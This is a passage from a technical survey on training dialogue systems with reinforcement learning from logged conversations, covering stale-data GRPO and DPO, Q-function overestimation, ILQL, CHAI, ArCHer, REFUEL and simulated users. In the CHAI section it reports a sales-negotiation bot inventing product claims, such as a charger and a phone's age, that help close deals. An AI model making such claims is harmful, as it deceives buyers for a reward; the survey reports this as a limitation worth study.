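The studies do not agree on a maximum age for the data. Ordinary GRPO collapsed in some of Song and colleagues' runs with a delay of seven updates or fewer, but it lost accuracy without collapsing in Zheng and colleagues' runs with a delay of 256. GSPO stayed stable in Zheng and colleagues' tests but did not reliably prevent collapse in Huang and colleagues'. The models, learning rates and batch sizes differed, and a single update can change a policy a lot or hardly at all. For a dialogue system, the effective sample size and the spread of the ratios are probably better guides to whether a log is still usable than the number of updates or days since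 the operator collected it.

Stale data can also reduce the variety of replies. *BAPO* (2025) found that entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probabilities, fell faster under GRPO when the data was older. In a retraining cycle, this would make the next correction harder.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* argues that importance weights alone are not enough to correct for data from an older policy. It derives an algorithm closely related to GRPO without assuming which policy produced the data, and proposes two principles for off-policy training: limiting the size of each update and actively choosing which data to train on.

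### DPO with fixed and fresh replies

DPO avoids importance weights by learning directly from comparisons. Substituting the reward formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$, into the pointwise reward-model loss cancels the unknown $Z$ and gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

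DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply $y_c$ relative to that of the rejected reply $y_r$. It needs no separate reward model, and its offline form needs no new replies. Online DPO uses the same loss, but the current policy generates the replies and a reward model or a person compares them.

A small example shows what can go wrong offline. Suppose the reference policy gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the dataset compares only A and B. Annotators slightly prefer B, by a score difference of 0.3. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when B is 0.91 times as likely as A. Both of these policies meet that condition exactly:

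| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.90 |

The second policy has learned the annotators' preference perfectly, yet it sends B less often than the reference policy did and sends C nine times out of ten. The loss is the same whether C is an excellent reply or a harmful one. In a real language model, replies share parameters, so the probability of C depends on how the model generalises. With online DPO, 99% of the pairs sampled from the second policy would include C, and the next round of judgments would show whether C was any good.

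Coverage may not fully explain online DPO's advantage, even though fresh samples include replies that a fixed dataset lacks. In 2024, Tang and colleagues tested this and other explanations in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Online methods did better, but neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap by itself. The gap also remained when they changed the type of loss, and larger policies did not appear to remove it.

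They also found that policies trained offline became better at telling which of two replies people would prefer, while policies trained online became better at writing good replies. The second policy in the example is an extreme case of the offline pattern, since it ranks A and B perfectly but mostly writes something else. Good accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a DPO-trained policy is ready for users.

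Zheng and colleagues' later results help separate the benefit of recent data from the benefit of data that is updated at all as the policy changes. M2PO worked with replies that were 256 updates old, so samples do not have to come from the latest version of the policy. But after the initial phase, those replies still came from a policy that kept learning, and a program scored each one. A fixed preference dataset is never updated to reflect the policy's new behaviour. The comparison is indirect because these experiments used GRPO-style training on mathematics, not DPO on conversations.

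Meta uses both offline and online DPO. After supervised fine-tuning, it runs offline DPO on a small set of preferences, mainly for urgent fixes to safety and style, and leaves improvements in engagement to online training. The chat model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, so Meta excluded the end-of-reply token from both DPO losses. Together with a penalty for long replies and a way of finding prompts that caused repetition, this change reduced these loops by 57.8% in live traffic.

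### Meta's tests with real users

Nie and colleagues ran two A/B tests that show how much these choices matter in a deployed dialogue system. In an A/B test, the operator randomly assigns users to different versions and compares what they do. Meta measures breadth as the average share of periods in the test week in which a person used the characters, and depth as the average amount of use among people who used them at all.

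| Change | Engagement depth | Engagement breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the latest model's traffic instead of earlier models' traffic | +10.6% | +1.6% |
| GRPO instead of online DPO | Not given | +1.52% |

In the first test, both versions started from the same checkpoint and wrote new final replies during training, so they differed only in their stored conversations. Importance weights for the final reply cannot correct for a mismatch in the earlier turns. The gain suggests that leaving this mismatch uncorrected makes the system worse, and especially reduces how much people use it.

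The age of the policy may not be the whole explanation, because the latest model's traffic also contains more recent topics, characters and users. That traffic would probably be more useful even if the policy had not changed. To separate the two effects, Meta would have to run an old and a new model at the same time and train separately on the traffic from each. The depth figure also leaves out people who did not use the characters during the test, so if one version attracts more casual users, its average depth can fall even when nobody uses it less.

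The second test compared two online methods with the same starting checkpoint and training data, so it doesn't directly measure how offline DPO performs. Nie and colleagues think GRPO did better because it uses the score of every reply in a group. If four replies score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, GRPO gives them advantages of about 1.15, 0.82, −0.82 and −1.15. A DPO pair made from the best and worst replies would ignore the other two replies and the size of the gap between the paired scores.

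Changing the prompts and changing the loss improved breadth by almost the same amount. Nie and colleagues report both gains without margins of error, so the small difference means little. They also say that several other design choices can matter more than the loss. Both tests measured engagement, not whether the replies became more accurate or better for the people who received them.

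## Learning the long-term value of a reply from logs

Meta's GRPO and DPO runs train only the final reply of a stored conversation, so they cannot measure whether a clarifying question helps three turns later. A Q-function estimates the return that follows a reply, including such later benefits, and an operator can train one from the same logs. However, the logs show how conversations went when the old policy wrote the later replies, and the new policy will write different ones.

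### Two ways to train a Q-function

Monte Carlo regression uses the returns in the log. For each logged reply $a_t$ in state $s_t$, training takes the return $G_t$ that followed and reduces the squared error

$$\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

Temporal-difference (TD) learning looks only one step ahead. It replaces $G_t$ with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\,\bar Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

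Here $\bar Q$ is a slightly older copy of the Q-function, so the targets come partly from the network's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. For free text the sum has too many terms to compute, so trainers average over a few replies sampled from $\pi$.

Monte Carlo regression on logged returns estimates the old policy's Q-function, because each return depends on the later replies that the old policy chose. Estimating the new policy's Q-function this way requires either conversations generated by the new policy or importance weights, which become very noisy in long conversations. TD learning can estimate it from the old logs. It takes only the reward and the user's next message from the log, which depend on the reply but not on which policy sent it, and the target uses the new policy's next reply. If the target uses the logged next reply instead, as in SARSA, TD learning also estimates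 the old policy's Q-function.

The two methods also make different kinds of error. In the first section's example, opening with the question about the device led to a solution at the fourth reply in 80% of conversations, so the Monte Carlo target is 0.729 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Suppose half of the customers use a phone and half use a laptop, and the desk solves 90% of phone problems and 70% of laptop problems. After the customer's answer, the true values are 0.729 and 0.567, so the TD target is 0.656 or 0.510. Its standard deviation is 0.073, a quarter of the Monte Carlo target's, so TD learning needs a sixteenth as many conversations for the same precision.

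That calculation assumes the values of the two next states are correct. If the estimate for phone users is 0.1 too high, the average target is 0.045 too high, and logging more openings does not remove the error. Monte Carlo targets have high variance but no such bias.

TD learning can also find a good opening that the old policy followed up badly. Suppose that after the question, the old policy sends the right link 30% of the time and generic advice otherwise. The link solves 90% of problems and the advice solves 20%, so the average return of the question is $0.9 \times 0.41 \approx 0.37$. If sending a reset link straight away has a value of 0.5, a policy based on Monte Carlo values will never ask the question. TD learning can estimate the question's value with the better follow-up, $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, from the same log.

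Snell and colleagues tested this with Wordle, a game where the player has six guesses to find a word. They built a dataset in which a strong player and a deliberately bad one used the same opening, while a third player took a different, mediocre route. ILQL, which uses TD learning, ranked the opening that led to the best games above the mediocre route. A method that took a single step of improvement from the logged returns ranked them the other way round. ILQL also did better on real Wordle games posted on Twitter.

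### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning assumes that the system will always send the best reply next, so its target uses a maximum instead of an average:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

Taking the maximum introduces a bias even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten replies all have a true value of 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate averages about 0.81 because it belongs to the reply with the most positive error. With 20,000 options, the vocabulary size in Jaques and colleagues' chatbots, it would average about 1.3, which is higher than any true value can be if a conversation's maximum return is 1.

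Computing targets repeatedly carries the error back to earlier turns. Suppose the only reward comes at the end of the dialogue, the system has ten equally good replies at each turn, the discount is 0.9, and each turn adds new errors of the same size.

| Decision | True value | Average highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Last reply | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| One turn earlier | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| Two turns earlier | 0.41 | 1.24 |

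A system that learns during live conversations can correct its overestimates. As Jaques and colleagues explain, overestimation leads it to try the replies it has the least data on, and the results correct the estimates. A system trained offline cannot try those replies during training, and collecting more copies of the logged replies does not correct its errors on unlogged ones. Its estimates for unlogged replies are first tested when the operator deploys the new policy, which then sends the most overrated replies to users.

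A common remedy is to train two Q-functions and use the lower estimate for each reply. If their errors were independent, this would reduce the average maximum in the ten-reply example from 0.81 to about 0.63. But both Q-functions learn from the same log, so they are likely to overestimate some of the same replies.

### How estimates can grow without limit

In a worse form of overestimation, the estimates keep growing during training. This can happen when a method combines function approximation (one network with shared weights estimates all the values), bootstrapping, and off-policy data. Reinforcement learning textbooks call this combination the "deadly triad".

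A Q-function with one weight $w$ is enough to show it. Let the value of a first clarifying question be $w$ and the value of a second be $2w$. On this support desk neither question ever helps, so both true values are 0. The old policy asked at most one question, but the new policy would ask two. When training reaches a logged first question, the reward is 0 and the new policy's next reply has an estimated value of $2w$. With a discount of 0.9, the target is $1.8w$, which is higher than the current estimate of $w$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

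$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(1.8w - w) = 1.08\,w$$

Raising the value of the first question also raises the value of the second, which raises the next target. Starting from 0.1, $w$ reaches about 220 after 100 updates. The log contains no second question whose result could lower $w$.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth:

- **Shared weights.** With a separate number for each reply, the first question's value would move to 0.9 times the second's and stop there. It would still be wrong, but it would not grow.
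- **Bootstrapping.** Monte Carlo targets would all be 0, so $w$ would shrink by 10% per update.
- **Off-policy data.** If the new policy had produced the log, training would also see second questions that earned nothing. Each of those updates subtracts $0.4w$, so one update on each question together reduces $w$ by 32%.

Calculating targets with an older copy of the network slows the growth in this example but does not prevent it. Training moves $w$ to 1.8 times its value in the old copy, and the next copy starts from there. Large networks do not always diverge, since they may generalise correctly from logged replies to unlogged ones. But an offline learner has no data to check this, so the practical methods limit how much it can rely on values for replies missing from the log.

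### Staying close to a language model

The earliest of these methods for chatbots is Way Off-Policy learning, which Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, built around a pretrained language model. The Q-function starts from that model's weights and treats each token as an action. Instead of the reward alone, training maximises the sum over tokens of

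$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $p$ is the pretrained model and $c$ sets how strong the penalty is compared with the reward. On average, the last two terms equal minus the KL divergence from $p$. The $\log p$ term makes implausible words expensive. A token with a probability of 0.0001 loses 6.9 more than one with a probability of 0.1, so at $c = 1$ it needs 6.9 more in reward to make up for it. The $-\log \pi$ term rewards variety.

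One version, Ψ-learning, also replaces the maximum in the target with a soft maximum, $\log \sum_a p(a \mid s)\,e^{q(s,a)}$, where $q$ is the estimated value without the $\log p$ term. If the ten replies in the earlier example are equally likely under $p$, the soft maximum averages 0.52 instead of 0.81. A reply with a tiny probability adds almost nothing to the sum unless its estimated value is very large.

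The method also estimates the next state's value cautiously. During training, it runs the target network several times, using dropout to switch off a different random set of units each time, and keeps the lowest prediction. Predictions should vary more for replies with little data, so keeping the lowest should reduce their estimates more. For example, suppose the predictions for a familiar reply have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.02, while those for an unfamiliar reply have a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.2. With five runs, the lowest predictions average 0.48 for the familiar reply and 0.37 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar reply now ranks higher.

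Both studies of this method tested it with human raters. The 2019 study used 14,232 logged replies from more than 40 chatbots for training, and 90 crowd workers gave 718 ratings after conversations of at least three turns. The 2020 study used 45,179 replies, and 80 workers gave 600 ratings after conversations of at least six turns. Workers rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy each from 1 to 7, for a maximum total of 35.

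| Training method | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 11.9 ± 1.6 | 8.7 ± 1.0 |
| Plain Q-learning with the dropout bound | 11.1 ± 1.8 | 9.4 ± 1.3 |
| Choosing among tokens sampled from the language model | 10.6 ± 1.6 | 10.2 ± 1.3 |
| KL penalty with Q-learning | 14.0 ± 1.8 | 12.2 ± 1.6 |
| KL penalty with Ψ-learning | 14.7 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 1.6 |
| Language model without reinforcement learning | Not given | 16.0 ± 1.9 |

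The KL penalty helped most. In both studies, the bots trained with it did significantly better as a group than the other reinforcement learning bots. Adding the dropout bound to plain Q-learning lowered the total score in one study and raised it in the other, by less than a point each time, so the experiments give little reason to rely on it by itself. Scores from the two studies are not directly comparable because the raters, rewards and minimum conversation lengths differed.

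Sampling tokens from the language model and picking the one with the highest Q-value produced the least fluent bot in both studies, although that bot scored well for diversity. The method was meant to keep replies realistic, but Jaques and colleagues argue that nothing kept the Q-function itself close to ordinary language, so its values for ordinary text became unreliable. If the Q-values are wrong, restricting the choice to sampled tokens is not enough to keep replies realistic.

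The last row matters most for an operator. In the 2020 study, the language model scored 3.9 points higher than the best trained bot, and 1.4 of those points came from diversity. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small log led the bots to concentrate on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards. In the 2019 study, the trained bots also received no better quality ratings than the language model. The two studies are good evidence for penalising departures from a language model during offline training, but they do not show that training with these rewards was worth doing.

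### Learning the best reply in the log

ILQL, which the section on policy forms described as a way to reweight tokens, avoids asking about unlogged replies when it calculates targets. It trains a value function $V$ alongside $Q$. The target for $Q$ is $r + \gamma V(s')$, and training fits $V$ to the Q-values of logged tokens with a lopsided squared error:

$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u < 0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

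Errors are weighted by $\tau$ when $V$ is too low and by $1-\tau$ when it is too high, and the resulting value is called an expectile. At $\tau = 0.5$ the weights are equal and $V$ becomes the average. A higher $\tau$ pushes $V$ towards the best logged option.

Suppose three replies appear equally often in the log, with Q-values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so their mean is 0.53. At $\tau = 0.9$, the best fit satisfies $0.9(0.9 - V) = 0.1\big[(V - 0.5) + (V - 0.2)\big]$, which gives $V = 0.8$. At $\tau = 0.99$, $V$ is 0.89. If the network wrongly gives some unlogged reply a Q-value of 2, $V$ does not change, because the loss includes only logged replies.

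The lopsided error applies only to the choice of reply. Training fits $Q$ with an ordinary squared error, which averages over the different ways users respond, so a lucky response is not mistaken for a good choice of reply. This average is less reliable for a reply that appears only once or twice in the log. If that reply happened to succeed, its Q-value may be high by chance, and a large $\tau$ will favour it.

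Snell and colleagues' image-guessing game shows when learning long-term value from logs is useful. A model plays the other speaker. The standard score counts only turns and omits the yes/no penalty described earlier, while a stricter version extends that penalty to other uninformative answers such as "I can't tell". "One-step" here means learning the value of the logged behaviour and improving on it once.

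| Method | Standard | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all games | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Fine-tuning on the best games | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| One-step method | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

The methods' standard scores are within 0.2 of each other, with margins of error of about 0.13. The original players were already playing well by that measure, so imitation was enough. ILQL had an advantage only when the reward favoured something the players had not been trying to do. Even then, the one-step method achieved 94% of ILQL's gain over ordinary fine-tuning under the yes/no penalty, and 88% under the stricter penalty. An operator who plans to retrain on new logs may therefore lose little by using the simpler method in each round.

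In the same test with the yes/no penalty, the Decision Transformer scored −6.70 and conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of replies that are not in the data, scored −7.32. An adaptation of Ψ-learning scored −10.05, barely better than ordinary fine-tuning. ILQL was also much less sensitive to its settings than conservative Q-learning, which matters offline because an operator cannot test many settings on users. ILQL took about twice as long to train as a supervised model.

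### Scoring only candidates that a language model would write

Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, kept the maximum but restricted what it could range over. Their system, also called CHAI, samples $N$ complete replies $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ from a fine-tuned GPT-2 model and uses the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le N} \bar Q(s', a_i)\Big]$$

With five equally good candidates and the same errors as before, the highest Q-value still averages about 0.73 instead of 0.5. The greater benefit is probably that the candidates resemble replies in the log, for which the Q-function's errors should be smaller. In use, CHAI combines five sampled sentences with five sampled prices and picks one of the 25 combinations at random, with probabilities given by a softmax of their Q-values.

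The task was to learn from logged negotiations between people how to sell items from 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. The reward was ten times the ratio of sale price to list price, or −20 if either side rejected the deal. Verma and colleagues tested each seller in 200 negotiations against each of five automated buyers. Revenue is a fraction of the list price and counts failed negotiations as zero.

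| Seller | Deals made | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| CHAI | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI with conservative Q-learning | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| Older system, rewarded for price | 42.4% | 0.42 |
| Older system, rewarded for long conversations | 80.4% | 0.66 |

The older system, designed by He and co-workers in 2018, chose dialogue acts and retrieved the wording. Its best version earned about as much as CHAI, but it needed hand-written categories and practice against a model of the buyer, while CHAI learned only from the log. The large gap between CHAI and its own language model shows that the sales depended on the Q-function and not just on fluent text. In one printed conversation, a buyer asks for a rent of \$3,000 and the language model without the Q-function replies with an offer of \$2,200.

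Sixteen people also negotiated twice with each of three systems and rated them from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, staying on topic and seeming human. CHAI scored 15.8 out of 20 in total, the language model 12.8 and the price-seeking older system 11.3. These results are more encouraging than those of the Way Off-Policy studies, perhaps because a negotiation has a clear goal. However, the study was small and measured how the conversation felt, not whether buyers got a fair deal.

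Verma and colleagues point out that nothing in CHAI's reward requires its replies to be true. In their example of a phone sale, CHAI generates claims that the phone comes with a charger and is only a month old, neither of which is in the advertisement. A Q-function trained on sales will assign a high value to such a claim if similar claims helped close deals in the log, and better estimates of long-term value would only make the policy use it more reliably.

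### A critic for turns and a policy for tokens

Token-level TD learning passes information about the outcome back one token at a time, so a conversation with ten replies of 64 tokens takes 640 steps, compared with ten at turn level. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reports that token-level ILQL needed more than ten days of training on one task, while imitating the best conversations took less than a day. But whole-reply methods such as CHAI can only choose among replies that a fixed language model generates.

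ArCHer combines the two levels, much as IterPO does. It repeats three steps:

1. It updates a turn-level Q-function towards $r + \gamma \bar V(s')$, using conversations from all earlier versions of the policy.
2. It samples new replies from the current policy and fits $V(s)$ to their Q-values, which gives the average value instead of a maximum.
3. It trains the language model token by token with REINFORCE, giving each complete reply its advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, as the reward.

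The third step needs no user, because the Q-function (or "critic") scores the reply. Under the paper's theoretical assumptions, a token-level critic's worst-case error can be larger by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. For replies of up to 64 tokens and a discount of 0.95, the factor is 7.6.

This does not contradict Snell and colleagues' finding that ILQL worked better on tokens than on whole questions, because their whole-question version only ranked samples from a fixed model, while ArCHer trains the model to write better ones. Zhou and colleagues saw the same difference when they adapted CHAI to learn from new conversations. The adapted CHAI improved faster than ArCHer at first but usually ended up worse.

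In most of its tests, ArCHer could keep collecting conversations. In Twenty Questions, the system tries to identify one of 157 words by questioning a small language model, and loses 1 point per question. PPO needed more than 100,000 games to reach an average score of about −17, and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. In a similar game, training was unstable when ArCHer learned from only the latest 48 games, and a larger store of past games made it stable.

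Training from a fixed log gave a very different result, as the same game shows.

| Offline method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Imitating all games | −16.8 |
| Imitating the best games | −15.4 |
| ArCHer, policy trained freely against the critic | −20 |
| The same, with an added imitation loss | −15.3 |
| ArCHer, critic follows the logged replies, policy uses weighted imitation | −14.5 |
| ArCHer, critic uses expectiles, policy uses weighted imitation | −14.1 |

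A score of −20 means the system never found the word. The critic in that run used the same expectile method as the critic in the best run, so avoiding a maximum in the targets was not enough to prevent this failure. The policy could still shift toward questions that the critic overrated, and there were no new games to correct the critic's estimates. Weighted imitation prevents this by training only on logged replies, each with a weight of $e^{\beta A}$, where $A$ is the reply's advantage. At $\beta = 2$, a reply with an advantage of 0.5 counts 2.7 times as much as one with an advantage of 0.

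The table suggests that, between deployments in a retraining cycle, using a critic to reweight logged data is safer than optimising freely against it. Free optimisation needs frequent new conversations. The best method beat imitating good games by only 1.3 questions, and the paper gives no margin of error for this difference.

### Comparing two futures

A Q-function is not the only way to train for the long term. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, propose REFUEL, which removes the critic. The current policy $\pi_t$ talks to a simulated user up to some turn and writes two different replies, $y$ and $y'$. It then continues the conversation from each, and a reward model scores both complete conversations as $R$ and $R'$. Training reduces

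$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2$$

The formula comes from the KL optimum in the section on policy forms. With the current policy as the reference and $Q$ as the reward, the best new policy is proportional to $\pi_t\,e^{\eta Q}$. Taking the log-ratio of the new policy to the current one for each reply and subtracting cancels the unknown normalising constant, as in DPO, and leaves $\eta$ times the difference between the two Q-values. The two scores give an unbiased estimate of that difference because the policy itself finished both conversations. If $\eta = 0.5$ and one conversation scores 0.8 higher, the target is to multiply the odds of its reply over the other by $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$.

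REFUEL uses Monte Carlo learning, so it avoids the instability of bootstrapping, but it needs new on-policy conversations for each round of training. It also needs to restart a conversation from the same point and try another reply, which is easy when a program plays the user but impossible with a real customer. An ordinary log records only one continuation of each reply, so REFUEL cannot learn from it directly.

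The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on conversations of up to five turns, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model simulating the user. GPT-4 compared the results with the untrained model's on 500 test prompts, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won. The first three methods listed use the same kind of regression as REFUEL.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
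|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the last reply, stored conversations | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Trained on every turn, stored conversations | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Trained on the last reply, its own conversations | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL: every turn, its own conversations | 55.2 | 58.8 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 70.4 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training on only the last reply of stored conversations produced the best of the trained models at turn 1 and the worst at turn 5. At test time, the later turns followed the model's own earlier replies, which the stored conversations did not contain. Switching to the model's own conversations raised the average by 2.7 points, and by 2.0 and 3.7 points when Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other algorithms. These results, from a setting where topics and users did not change, support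 Meta's finding that recent conversations make better training data.

The extra benefit of training every turn is less certain. It raised the average from 54.2 to 56.6, but at turn 5 the difference was only 0.8 points, and sampling error on each figure is about 2.2 points. REFUEL beat the much larger Llama model at turns 4 and 5 but lost to it on average. Training and testing also used the same simulated user, so some of the improvement may come from learning how that user behaves.

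Gao and colleagues also tested REFUEL with user questions fixed in advance. It won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, against 80.2% for training the last reply on the model's own conversations. On UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%. Fixing the questions avoids relying on a learned user, but it also removes the main reason for planning in dialogue, which is that a reply can change what the user asks next.

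### When imitating the best conversations is enough

Filtering fine-tunes the model only on the replies or conversations with the highest returns. It is much simpler than any of these methods and has no Q-function that could overestimate or diverge.

Sodhi and colleagues compared offline methods to show how well this can work. They trained an 82-million-parameter model on human agents' replies, then had it write new replies and scored each by whether it closely matched the human's in meaning. They fine-tuned on either 20% or 80% of those data. The table gives the percentage of close matches for filtering and the Decision Transformer.

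| Dataset | Starting model | Filtering, 20% | Decision Transformer, 20% | Filtering, 80% | Decision Transformer, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 27.6 | 28.1 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 32.1 |
| Travel and restaurant bookings | 13.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| Film tickets | 44.6 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 46.0 |

The Decision Transformer was better with little data, because it also learns from the bad replies that filtering discards. With more data, the difference shrank, and filtering scored higher on bookings. With a 355-million-parameter model, the customer service scores were almost equal at 33.1% and 33.4%. Human raters scored 100 examples from 1 to 3 for similarity to the agent's reply, giving the starting model 1.98, filtering 2.27 and the Decision Transformer 2.36. Both improvements over the starting model were statistically significant.

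ILQL did well when it was used only to rank finished replies from the starting model. On customer service, it raised the share of close matches from 25.1% to 28.5%, compared with 26.6% for filtering. On film tickets, it scored 43.9%, about the same as the Decision Transformer's 44.2%. PPO, which generated new replies during training, did worse than the Decision Transformer on all three datasets and took about four times as long as filtering per pass through the data.

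These tests could not show the main advantage of a Q-function because the reward covered a single reply. Sodhi and colleagues also argue that parts of different examples can rarely be combined in text generation, since texts with different openings never become identical. A network may still detect that two conversations have reached a similar point, and Snell and colleagues' results suggest that this can help when the log contains few good examples.

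The number of good replies a solution requires helps in choosing between filtering and a Q-function. If a solution takes four good replies in a row and the old policy gets each right half the time, one conversation in 16 contains the whole sequence, so filtering leaves plenty to imitate. If the policy gets each right 10% of the time, only one in 10,000 does. A Q-function can also learn from the many conversations that contain just one or two of the good replies, if its estimates are accurate.

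Filtering also keeps some bad replies that happened to succeed. Suppose the old policy sends two replies equally often, and one solves the problem 60% of the time and the other 30%. A third of the successful conversations will contain the worse reply, so the next policy will still send it a third of the time. After another round of logging and filtering, its share falls to a fifth. The policy improves slowly, but it stays close to replies that users have already received.

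## Simulated users and planning

A user simulator predicts how users would have answered replies they never received, which logs do not record. The policy can then train on simulated conversations, where a bad reply harms no one. However, the policy may learn behaviour that works on the simulator but not on people.

### What a simulator has to predict

To stand in for a user, a simulator must predict the user's next message, the reward, and whether the conversation ends at every turn. An error in any of these predictions can skew the policy. For example, a simulator that writes realistic messages but ends conversations too late would make a tedious system look acceptable.

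The oldest simulators are scripts. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) used one to simulate people booking cinema tickets. Each conversation starts with a goal made up of constraints (such as the film and the number of tickets) and requests (such as the cinema and the start time). An "agenda-based" script keeps a list of what the user still has to say or find out, and works through it. The reward is easy to compute because the program can check whether the ticket meets every constraint, but a script covers only the behaviour its designers thought of.

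A small network can learn the user's behaviour from logs instead. Peng and colleagues' world model takes the conversation state $s$ and the system's action $a$, computes one shared summary $h$, and derives all three predictions from it:

$$h = \tanh(W_h(s,a) + b_h)$$
$$\text{user's act} \sim \text{softmax}(W_a h + b_a), \qquad r = W_r h + b_r, \qquad P(\text{end}) = \sigma(W_t h + b_t)$$

This network predicts a dialogue act, such as a request for the cinema showing a given film, and another component puts the act into words. Predicting an act is far easier than writing a sentence because there are only 11 kinds of act and 16 kinds of detail.

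Most recent simulators are language models that write the user's messages in full. Developers either prompt an ordinary assistant model to play a user or train a model on messages from real users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, orders simulated users by complexity, from cooperative customers to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones. Rewards become more complex along with the users, because a simple success signal does not measure whether the system handled an upset user well.

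### Deep Dyna-Q step by step

Peng and colleagues first pretrained both the policy and the world model on 280 labelled conversations. They also filled the system's memory with 100 conversations held by a simple rule-based system. Training then repeats three steps:

1. **Learn from a real conversation.** The system talks to one user, usually choosing the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one. It stores every turn and takes one Q-learning step on 16 stored turns.
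2. **Fit the world model.** The world model takes one training step on 16 stored real turns, to predict the user's act, the reward and the ending more accurately.
3. **Plan.** The system draws a user goal, holds a conversation of up to 40 turns with the world model, and takes another Q-learning step on simulated turns. It does this $K$ times.

With $K = 10$, 100 real conversations come with 1,000 simulated ones. The reward was 80 for a correct booking and −40 for a failure, with 1 subtracted for each turn.

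In the main experiment, the scripted simulator replaced real users, so the world model had to imitate a script. The table gives the percentage of successful bookings, averaged over five training runs with 2,000 test conversations each.

| Training | 100 "real" conversations | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 42.6 | 53.1 | 64.8 |
| $K = 5$ | 60.6 | 71.3 | 73.7 |
| $K = 10$ | 66.2 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
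| $K = 10$, world model never updated | 58.8 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| No planning, 5 times the real conversations | 65.6 | 73.4 | 75.8 |
| No planning, 10 times the real conversations | 79.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 |

Planning with $K = 10$ reached a 50% success rate after about 50 real conversations, compared with 180 without planning. Adding ten simulated conversations for each real one helped slightly more than collecting five times as many real conversations, but clearly less than collecting ten times as many.

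Peng and colleagues then trained the systems with people, who received a goal and could give up at any time. After 100 conversations, the system without planning had a success rate of 0%, against 46% for $K = 5$ and 56% for $K = 10$. After 200, the rates were 45%, 60% and 73%. In an example from the paper, the system without planning asks which cinema the user would like. The user asks which ones are available, and the system keeps repeating its questions until the user gives up. The gains are large, but each figure averages only two training runs. The paper also describes runs of 150 conversations but reports results up to 200.

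Even crude simulations teach the policy something early in training, but Peng and colleagues found that such simulations are likely to do harm once the policy is good. They therefore used a hand-written rule to reduce the amount of planning, $K$, late in training, for instance after 150 conversations.

### Rejecting poor simulations

Su, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q*, replaced this rule with a filter. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell real conversations from simulated ones. It reads a conversation $x$ and outputs a probability $D(x)$ that the conversation is real. Training increases

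$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The system uses a simulated conversation for planning only if the discriminator's score $D(x)$ is between 0.45 and 0.55, a range in which the discriminator cannot distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. It keeps generating conversations until enough pass. The discriminator and the world model both continue to learn from new real conversations, so as the world model improves, simulated conversations must be more realistic to pass.

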